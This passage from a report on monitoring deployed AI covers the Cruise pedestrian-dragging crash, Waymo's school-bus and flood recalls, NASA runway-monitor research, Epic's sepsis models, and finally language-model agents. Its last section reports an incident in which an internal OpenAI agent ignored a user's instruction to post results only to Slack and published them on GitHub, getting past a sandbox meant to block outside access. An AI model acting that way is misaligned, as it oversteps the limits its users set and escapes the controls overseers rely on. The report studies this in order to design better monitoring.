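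Article 72 arguably requires data that let the provider judge whether the system is still safe, and an authority could object that these data do not. But to object, its inspector would have to think of cardiac arrests without any cue from the plan.

Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a law can leave the choice of signals open and still require the provider to justify it. For each hazard in its analysis, the provider would have to state which signal would reveal it, the threshold, the response and the deadline, or admit that it has no such signal. Even an inspector with no medical training could then see the problem if the entry "life-threatening call ranked as minor" listed a weak signal or none.

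This would cost small providers more than a general plan does, and any hazard left out of the analysis would also be absent from the table. It would still be much better than a plan that need not mention hazards. The Commission could include such a table in the template due in September 2027, though providers would be free to ignore it.

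## What is monitored on automated vehicles and aircraft, and what was missed?

The law lets operators choose most of the signals they monitor, so the public usually learns what a driverless fleet observes only after something has gone wrong. The fullest account concerns Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Parts of Exponent's report are blacked out to protect business information.

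### What a Cruise car checked

The cars continuously checked their own hardware and software. A malfunction put a car into one of five *degraded states*, which determined what it did next:

1. carry on until the end of the shift;
2. finish the trip and return to base;
3. pull over at the side of the road;
4. slow gradually to a stop, away from places such as intersections;
5. stop quickly in its lane.

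These checks caught a problem on the morning of the crash. The car signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration, and staff cleaned the sensors and confirmed that the problem was gone.

A separate system detected collisions, estimated their severity and selected a manoeuvre. The table shows how much of this the two investigations reveal.

| What the operator could observe | What the investigations disclose | What they leave out |
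|---|---|---|
| Health of sensors and computers | Continuous checks and the five degraded states | The numerical limits |
| Collisions | Estimates of the type of object, the side of the car it hit and the likely injury | Most of the inputs and the threshold, which are blacked out |
| Calls for remote assistance | An automatic connection and video after a collision | Totals for the fleet |
| Near misses, traffic violations, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) | Only what happened in this crash | How Cruise tracked them across the fleet |

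Both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work, so the gaps in the last column do not show that Cruise failed to track these things.

The degraded states all describe something that has broken, but Exponent found no evidence that anything had broken on the evening of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that engineers also have to look for functional insufficiencies, the weaknesses in a working design that ISO 21448 covers.

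### The car that pulled over with a person underneath

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian crossed ahead of them against her own signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car started to pull over a twentieth of a second later.

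It did so because the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was lying out of the lidars' view, except for one raised leg bent towards the neighbouring lane. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position.

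Several signals were inconsistent with a side impact or showed that something was wrong under the car. Exponent gives their times relative to when the car hit her.

| Seconds | Signal | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Something occupies the space in front of the car | Braked and steered |
| 0.23 | Anti-lock braking activates as the left front wheel runs over her | Stopped at 1.78, moved off at 1.83 |
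| 0 to 8.8 | The left side camera shows her feet and lower legs | Detected the legs briefly but did not track them |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body resists the car's movement | Drove on |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | Entered a degraded state and came to rest at 8.8 |

A monitor for malfunctions therefore ended the dragging. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor measured a physical effect, so it reacted without identifying the cause. But it took four seconds from the start of the second movement to detect a problem, and the car took another three to stop.

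The first signal in the table would have been more useful. The car braked because it had detected something directly in front of it, but a quarter of a second later the collision system located the object at the car's side. A check comparing the two results would not have required a new sensor.

Even earlier, almost five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either path would cross the car's own. Exponent's figures suggest the car could have avoided her if it had reacted to the first collision, although Exponent says it might not have been able to. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a standstill at that speed. Even with a half-second delay, it would have stopped before she landed in its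 lane.

If the car had waited until the pedestrian landed in its lane, it would have had to brake at that instant to avoid her. Koopman treats this as proof that the car could have stopped in time, but that would have left the car no time to detect her. The stronger argument is that a collision in the next lane should itself have triggered braking.

### What the staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving. One operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Even so, the incident team in San Francisco first labelled the crash minor, based on a description from remote assistance, and took two hours to raise it to the highest level.

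The car's full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't notify anyone at Cruise until 6:28, because it sent notifications only after processing all the car's other data. By then an engineer had found the dragging in data from the remote assistance centre and had told colleagues at 3:45. The company had recorded the decisive evidence several times but had no trigger to send it to the people in charge.

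The evidence did not reach the regulator promptly either. Koopman reports that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. It then recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) is dated 2 November, but NHTSA gives the filing date as 7 November. The recall covered cases where a car pulls over after a collision when it should stay put, for example because a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it had installed a software fix on its supervised test fleet. The defect Cruise described did not include the car's failure to react when the Nissan hit someone in the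 next lane.

### A requirement for the seconds after a collision

A monitoring requirement that would have prevented the dragging might read:

The safety case depends on nobody being under the car or touching it when it moves. Ten times a second, the car checks for contact with an object, anti-lock braking and wheel slip, and checks whether it has lost track of anyone within ten metres. If it detects contact with anything that may be a person, or loses track of someone and detects wheel slip or anti-lock braking within five seconds, it stops and stays there. A remote operator connects within 15 seconds, calls the emergency services if anyone may be hurt, and checks live images from every side. Only that operator may release the car, and only after establishing where everyone is.

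The numbers are illustrative. The first condition alone would have kept the car where it stopped, because Cruise's collision system already treated every object other than a large vehicle as a possible person.

The drawback is that a car might block a lane after a harmless bump until somebody looks at the images. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. A short wait is better than the risk of driving over someone, but the operator needs enough remote staff to keep it short.

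A hazard analysis could have produced this requirement beforehand, although the analysis is easier in hindsight. It doesn't require predicting the exact sequence of events, including the Nissan's role. Few analysts would have predicted that sequence, and Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". An STPA analyst would have asked when the command to pull over after a collision is dangerous, and an obvious answer is when someone is under the car. The emergency stop after frontal impacts suggests that Cruise's designers had thought about this danger. The analyst would then have looked for reasons why the car might pull over anyway, and a wrong estimate of the point of impact is one of the first to consider.

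### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo taxi driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and gave media reports as the reason in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

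The next evidence also came from outside the company. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a November letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations. By January the count was 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Government Technology reported the district's complaint that Waymo's software updates were not working.

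Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, says Waymo informed NHTSA on 10 December, while *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus*, a copy of the recall listing, gives 8 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to software released from 20 August and replaced on 5 November, before Waymo filed the recall. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault or made it worse.

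In the recall report, Waymo states that no collisions occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the cars were supposed to keep children safe by staying stopped near school buses. When they didn't, the children's safety depended on pedestrian detection alone. Twenty passes without a collision are weak evidence that this detection is reliable. If one pass in seven led to a collision, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 20. In its request for information, NHTSA expressed concern that such behaviour could increase the risk of injury.

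Ordinary fleet statistics would hardly have shown the problem. There were no crashes, and Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so 19 violations come to about one per five million miles. The relevant rate is violations per stopped school bus the cars met. If they met 400 in Austin, for example, they passed nearly one in 20.

A suitable requirement might read:

The safety case depends on a car staying stopped for a school bus until the bus has turned off its red lights and folded in its stop arm. Each school day, software selects every recording in which a car passed a stationary vehicle the size of a bus, however the car classified it, and reviewers check the recordings by the next morning. School districts can also report violations to a contact who replies the same day. Within 24 hours of a single confirmed violation, the operator starts keeping the fleet off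 school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. The head of safety may lift the restriction once the corrected software has handled 300 varied encounters without a violation.

Selecting vehicles by size matters because a car that fails to recognise a school bus will not record that it passed one. As with 300 injected faults, finding no failures would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent, provided the encounters resemble those on the road. The operator should run the same test before each software release.

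A hazard analysis could have produced this requirement more easily than the one for Cruise, because the rule is already in traffic law. STPA covers this particular error, a command that ends too soon. NHTSA said the Atlanta car "failed to remain stopped", which implies that it stopped and then drove off. If Waymo had a monitor for this, it did not lead to a fix before a television station showed the problem to the public.

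### A flooded road

A later Waymo recall concerned the limits of the ODD. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. The recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system as they were before "operational changes" made that day.

Flooding is harder to monitor than darkness or heavy rain, because a camera or lidar may detect the water's surface without measuring its depth. An operator whose ODD excludes deep water probably also needs signals from outside the car, such as flood warnings, river gauges and reports from other vehicles. Once one car has found a flooded road, the operator can close that road to the rest of the fleet, even if the other cars' own sensors could not detect the danger.

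### Monitors at five levels of an aircraft

Aviation engineers have worked out more systematically where such checks belong. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, divide the monitors for an autonomous aircraft into five levels:

- a single item, such as a lidar that must produce a reading every second;
- a system, such as a position estimate checked against several different sensors;
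- the whole aircraft, which must start to climb within three seconds of a command to climb;
- the mission, which must still be feasible in the aircraft's current condition;
- the operation, which might have to stay inside a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the permitted area.

The rule about climbing compares a command with its effect, so it would catch a jammed control surface as well as a software error. The wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise car worked similarly, by comparing how the wheels actually turned.

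### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

The runway system developed at NASA is an example of a monitored system whose main component is a neural network. A camera on the wing films the runway, and the network uses each image to estimate *e*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and *h*, the angle between its heading and the runway.

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list 28 requirements for the monitor. Some concern the network's output, which must not freeze for long or jump around. Others concern the camera image, which must be neither too dark nor too blurred, or the aircraft, which must start close to its intended position. One rule raises an alarm if the following holds for ten seconds without a break:

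*e* > *θ* and *h* > 0.

Here *θ* is a limit near the right side of the runway, and a positive *h* means the aircraft is pointing further to the right. Either condition can be harmless alone, because an aircraft near the edge may be steering back, and one in the middle has room to correct its heading.

To set the limits, the team needed to know where the system fails. One simulator can complete only about 20 runs down the runway an hour, so the team's software chooses each new run using a statistical model built from the earlier ones. The model predicts how far the aircraft will stray from each starting position and heading, and the software concentrates on starts close to the boundary between success and failure. The monitor uses a simple shape, such as an ellipse, to check whether the aircraft is starting within the safe region.

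The analysis also revealed a weakness that a monitor could correct. The developers had trained the network only on images taken at 9:00. Earlier in the day the images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway and the system practically stopped working. He and Schumann therefore allow it to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

That limit looks too generous. They report that performance drops after 14:00, and in the earlier study by He and colleagues it was satisfactory only until about 13:00. Time of day is also only a proxy for the light, so a limit that suits a runway in June may be wrong for the same runway in December. The angle of the sun would be a better signal.

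Dirt on the lens mattered only in certain places, mainly near the horizon and close to the front wheel, so a monitor that shut the system down for every speck would raise many needless alarms. Of the two networks He and Schumann compared, the one with better overall performance was more sensitive to dirt in these areas. Their monitor switches to the other network when dirt appears there. A rule limits how often it may switch, since it could otherwise keep alternating between the two.

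The weakest part of the design is that, apart from a comparison with the navigation system at the start, the requirements rely on *e*, the network's own estimate of its distance from the centreline. If the network developed the steady sideways error that Sharifi and colleagues found, *e* would stay close to zero and the rule about the right-hand side would not raise an alarm. Continuous comparison with satellite navigation could reveal the error, but He and Schumann do not count their navigation data as verified.

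### How far these monitors are from certified service

All the runway results come from a flight simulator. The results from He and Schumann include how often the aircraft stayed within its limits, but not how often the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a failure, so there is still no basis for the error rates a safety case would need. The limits also depend on how closely simulated shadows, dirt and fog resemble real ones.

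The monitor is easier to certify than the neural network because it is conventional software that engineers can check with existing methods. The established aviation software standard, DO-178C, does not cover the network. The team used EASA's objectives as a guide rather than to apply for approval. The earlier study deferred a certifiable design to future work.

The monitoring software has also been used outside the runway system. Schirmer and colleagues report that NASA first designed it for an experimental electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, where one rule required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. Engineers have since used it on a humanoid robot and prepared it for NASA's planned lunar space station. These uses do not amount to approval for a learned component in passenger service.

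Approval will probably come sooner for operations where failure can do little damage. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a drone that falls out of the sky once every thousand hours. The drone is unsafe, but operating it may still be safe if it flies only over unpopulated land. The monitor then mainly has to check the drone's position against a known boundary.

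## What do hospitals monitor in clinical AI, and what was missed?

Clinical AI always works on patients, so hospitals can't lower the risk the way a drone operator can by flying over empty land. They do have one advantage over driverless fleet operators, because staff record what happens to nearly every patient afterwards. However, these records arrive late, and the model's alerts can change what goes into them.

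Ranjbar and Ravn's *Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitals*, a study of a large Norwegian hospital, concludes that monitoring has to cover a model's inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. The table applies this to a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail.

| Signal | When it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
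| Input data, such as age and laboratory values | At once | A change may not affect accuracy |
| Share of patients with an alert | Same day | It rises if patients are sicker and also if the model is wrong |
| Clinicians' responses, such as dismissing an alert or ordering a test | Minutes to hours | A busy nurse may dismiss a correct alert |
| Diagnosis | Hours if software calculates it from the record, longer if it comes from billing codes | It depends on the definition and on which tests doctors ordered |
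| Outcome, such as death or readmission | Days to months | It also depends on treatment |

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that among patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital, half met the sepsis criteria within five hours of admission, but the median time from admission to discharge or death was 11 days. Ranjbar and Ravn warn that diagnosis codes are often late and inaccurate, and that separate computer systems within a hospital can keep a monitor from reading anything except the model's inputs.

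### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's patient record software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2018, Epic released a model that repeatedly calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals had already installed, using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in just 183 stays,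 or one in every 38 with an alert.

Epic disputed the result, partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but objected to its use of billing codes, which record the timing of sepsis imprecisely.

Kamran and colleagues showed that timing matters a great deal by evaluating the same model on 77,582 stays and varying only the point after which they stopped counting its predictions. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

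| Predictions counted until | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| The first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise and trigger an alert for a condition the doctor already suspected. Part of the drop may instead be because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. A requirement to "keep the AUROC above 0.8" needs to specify a cut-off time, because this model would pass or fail depending on which one the hospital picked.

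### Switched off in April 2020

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

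Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts but cannot explain the rise in the number of alerts. If only patients without alerts had left, there would still have been 953 alerts, or 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The other 410 must have come from new patients or patients whose condition was different.

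It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them spurious because the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, but the letter gives no figures, and the count of alerts in 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. Karandeep Singh of Michigan is an author of both papers. Pausing the alerts was reasonable even if many were correct, since nurses can check only a limited number, and the usual treatment for bacterial sepsis may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

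The hospital learned of the problem from its nurses, although a very simple monitor could have found it. For eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9 and 10 per cent. It reached 15 per cent in the week that began 14 days after the first case, and Michigan did not pause the model until the following week. A requirement based on this signal might read:

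Ward staff can check sepsis alerts for about one patient in ten each day. Every morning, software calculates the share of inpatients who had an alert in the previous 24 hours. If this share exceeds 13 per cent on two consecutive days, a sepsis specialist reviews 30 of these alerts by the following evening. If fewer than three were useful, the chair of the hospital's AI committee pauses the alerts the same day and ward staff return to screening by hand. Only the committee may switch the alerts back on.

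The figures are illustrative, apart from the usual alert rate. Published plans tend to be slower. The example plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, requires a review every quarter and a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10 per cent. These are proper thresholds, but the whole first wave of the pandemic could have passed between two quarterly reviews.

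### A better model with many false alarms

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that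 began within the next 12 hours.

The threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may miss far more patients than it expects. The model also has no reliable score in the first hour if blood test results are not yet available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period, and the study excluded them. A hospital that measures accuracy only on patients with a score would never count such patients as missed.

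### Why a successful alert looks false

A model that predicts harm is useful if doctors can prevent the harm, but when they do, the prediction looks wrong. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If the risk is high, the doctor can book an early follow-up appointment.

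Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and the appointments prevent 30 readmissions. The figures are invented.

| | Readmitted without appointments | Readmitted with appointments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with an alert | 40 | 10 |
| 900 patients without an alert | 10 | 10 |

Without the appointments, 40 per cent of the alerts are correct and the model catches 40 of 50 readmissions, or 80 per cent. With them, only 10 per cent of the alerts look correct and the model seems to catch 10 of 20, or 50 per cent, even though its predictions are the same. A hospital that relies on the second set of figures might withdraw a model that prevents 30 readmissions per 1,000 patients.

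A model that really had got worse could produce the same counts as the right-hand column if it were used on healthier patients. Here again, a safe and an unsafe state look identical in the alerts and outcomes, so the hospital needs other information.

In a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treating flagged patients affects a model's measured performance. They took a published model and its patient data, randomly marked some untreated flagged patients as treated, and deleted the bad outcome for some of them. The measured AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, treating an extra 16 per cent of patients made the measured share of cases caught about 40 per cent too low, and the measured share of alerts that were correct about 65 per cent too low.

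They propose adding the prevented events back in. If *K* is the share of all patients whose event the alerts prevented, then

true share of correct alerts = observed share + *K* / (share of patients flagged).

In the example, this gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, the correct figure. But the hospital can't observe *K*, so it has to estimate how well the appointments work and how many more of them doctors book because of the model. If it estimates *K* as 0.02 instead of 0.03, the result is 0.30, and the model appears to have lost a quarter of its accuracy.

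The hospital can estimate *K* properly only if it accounts for everything that affects both who gets treatment and who falls ill. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether it has. Their correction also allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit the sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

The most reliable remedy is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and see what happens to them. In the example, the hospital would need to hide about 92 alerts to measure the 40 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. About 28 of those patients would be readmitted when an appointment could have prevented it. Some hospitals might accept that for readmissions, but it would be very hard to justify for sepsis or cardiac arrest.

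Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead add up small differences between predicted and observed risk until the total crosses a limit, adjusting for treatment. Their simulations suggest that detection can take longer when clinicians trust the model too much, which is when a fault would do the most damage. Ansari and colleagues note that the method detects a change but doesn't measure its size. A hospital could also monitor overall death or readmission rates, but these vary with the seasons, staffing and new treatments.

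In sepsis, the bias can run in the opposite direction. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so the patient meets the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably with the new version. The figures also don't count untreated sepsis as a miss, because those patients don't meet the definition.

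### X-rays before and during the pandemic

Models that read images largely avoid this problem, because treatment after an X-ray doesn't change what the X-ray shows. Hospitals still need someone to label the images, so a monitor that could detect trouble from the images alone would help.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of monitoring a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. One method tracked the model's AUROC, averaged over the conditions. The other used a statistical test to compare recent images and model outputs with earlier ones. The AUROC hardly moved during the first wave. The statistical test detected the change, though with a delay.

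So tracking performance alone did not reveal that the patients had changed. The experiment does not show that the change harmed anyone, and if the model was as accurate on the new X-rays as on the old ones, the alarm was arguably false. Guérin and colleagues made the same objection to monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. Kore and colleagues treat the alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model, which seems right, especially for a new disease that the model wasn't trained to recognize.

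Averaging scores across conditions also made changes harder to detect. When the team artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3 per cent, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. A hospital should therefore track each important condition separately.

The statistical test has its own weaknesses. It detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 per cent, and the team could not explain why. It detected a 40 per cent increase in male patients with samples of 4,000 images, but never with samples of 500. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day needs 40 days to collect 4,000.

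Other studies suggest that whether changed images reduce accuracy depends on the model and the change. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its accuracy fell whenever the scanner manufacturer, the patients' age group or the department changed, and a drift test clearly detected most of these changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* detected a switch from adults' to children's X-rays, but that is a much cruder change than a gradual shift in a hospital's patients. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three kinds of change in its title and evaluates label-free monitoring of chest X-rays. Each alarm about a harmless change leads to an unnecessary review by the hospital.

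### What hospitals say they do

The best recent figures come from a survey of US hospitals in 2024, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Of these hospitals:

- 82 per cent had evaluated models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias;
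- 79 per cent had evaluated or monitored models after installation, but only 58 per cent had done so for all or most of them;
- 18 per cent did not know whether they had.

The remaining 3 per cent or so said they had not. The "don't know" answers are revealing because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

The 79 per cent probably overstates how much continuous monitoring takes place. A single check a month after installation could count towards it, and the published results don't cover thresholds, frequency or responses. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not answer. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, claims that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. It gives no figure, but its claim and the 79 per cent could both be true if most hospitals check once and then stop.

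Responsibility for evaluating AI is usually shared, and 74 per cent of the hospitals named more than one group. A special committee or task force evaluated AI at 66 per cent of the hospitals, department heads at 60 per cent and IT staff at 41 per cent. The survey doesn't report how many people do the work or how much time they have. Researchers quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) suggest that some hospitals skip thorough evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical skills or the belief that nobody requires it. Local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in a larger hospital group.

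### What incident reports capture

Databases of adverse events are a poor substitute for monitoring. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a 2026 review of evidence on medical devices in general, lists under-reporting, incomplete information, late signals and missing denominators among the databases' weaknesses. Like NHTSA's crash reports, the databases can't give a rate of adverse events without a count of how often the devices were used.

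AI adds a further difficulty because a missed prediction rarely looks like an incident. Each of the 1,709 sepsis cases that the Epic model missed at Michigan would have looked like ordinary sepsis to ward staff, who had no reason to report a missing alert. Researchers found the pattern only when they compared the model's scores with diagnoses for thousands of patients.

Many tools are also outside the reporting system. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* noted after the 2021 study that Epic's model had not needed FDA review and that nobody was required to report on its performance centrally. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has an entry for the model, but one of the reports filed there, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), is a news article about the new version, not an account of what happened to a patient. Even among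 FDA-approved healthcare AI products, only about 9 per cent included a plan for surveillance after release, according to a study by Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

### Vendor, hospital or regulator?

The vendor knows how the model works and can compare results across hospitals. It could notice that a software update had reduced accuracy at 50 sites, even if each site saw only a small dip. But a vendor has a commercial interest in good results, and the first sepsis model shows how much a favourable definition or cut-off time can improve them.

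Hospitals have the patients and the outcome data, and they can switch a model off immediately. Finlayson and colleagues want a hospital committee to track changes in equipment, medical-record software and patients, while clinicians report when a model's output conflicts with their own judgement. They also suggest running a model silently before anyone acts on it. The differences between the four health systems in the 2026 study also support local checks, but small hospitals often have nobody to do them. Epic has tried to reduce the work with free software that automates data collection, the most time-consuming step, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). A hospital that uses it still needs someone to interpret the results and decide what to do, and it relies on a tool made by the same vendor as the model being checked.

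A regulator could require every vendor to use the same definitions and publish results by site, which neither a vendor nor a single hospital is likely to do alone. But a regulator would be too slow to respond to an event like the rise in alerts in spring 2020. European law already divides the duties between provider and deployer, but Ranjbar and Ravn note that under European medical device rules, a hospital that finds a fault may have to wait for a new certification before it can use an improved model.

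It makes sense for hospitals to watch alert rates and pause models, for vendors to pool results across sites and warn their customers, and for regulators to require both groups to do so. Large hospital groups or universities could do the local work for small hospitals. A known problem can persist even when the evidence is public. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version.

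## What must be observed when the system is an AI agent?

A sepsis model produces a score and a pedestrian detector draws boxes, so their developers can say in advance what a wrong output would be. This is much harder for a *language-model agent*, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result, until it judges the task finished. *Tools* are the programs the agent uses to act.

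### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose a company asks an agent to write its monthly sales report. The user can describe a good report only roughly, and two runs with the same instruction may take different steps to produce one. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, describes goals such as "use tools safely" as partial and dependent on context, which makes them poorly suited to use as triggers. Only 14 of the papers deal mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time. This count doesn't measure the quality of those papers, but it suggests that researchers have paid little attention to long-running behaviour.

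The agent has no fixed operational design domain (ODD) either. Engineers can list the light levels and road types for a car, but an agent's surroundings include every file, website and program its tools can reach, and these change daily. The nearest substitute is its *authorisation scope*, the list of accounts, files and sites it may use, which a monitor can check fairly easily.

The agent can still cause harm while staying within its scope. The sales agent is allowed to read customer records, because the figures come from them, and to post charts on the company's public website. It could therefore publish the customer records using only permitted actions. Nobody can review every sequence of actions beforehand, since 20 permitted actions allow 8,000 sequences of three steps and about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

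OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. A user told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so, although its test environment should have blocked outside access. Submitting code to GitHub is ordinary work for a coding agent, and it was wrong here only because the user had restricted posting to Slack. Staff closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

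### From a loss to five signals

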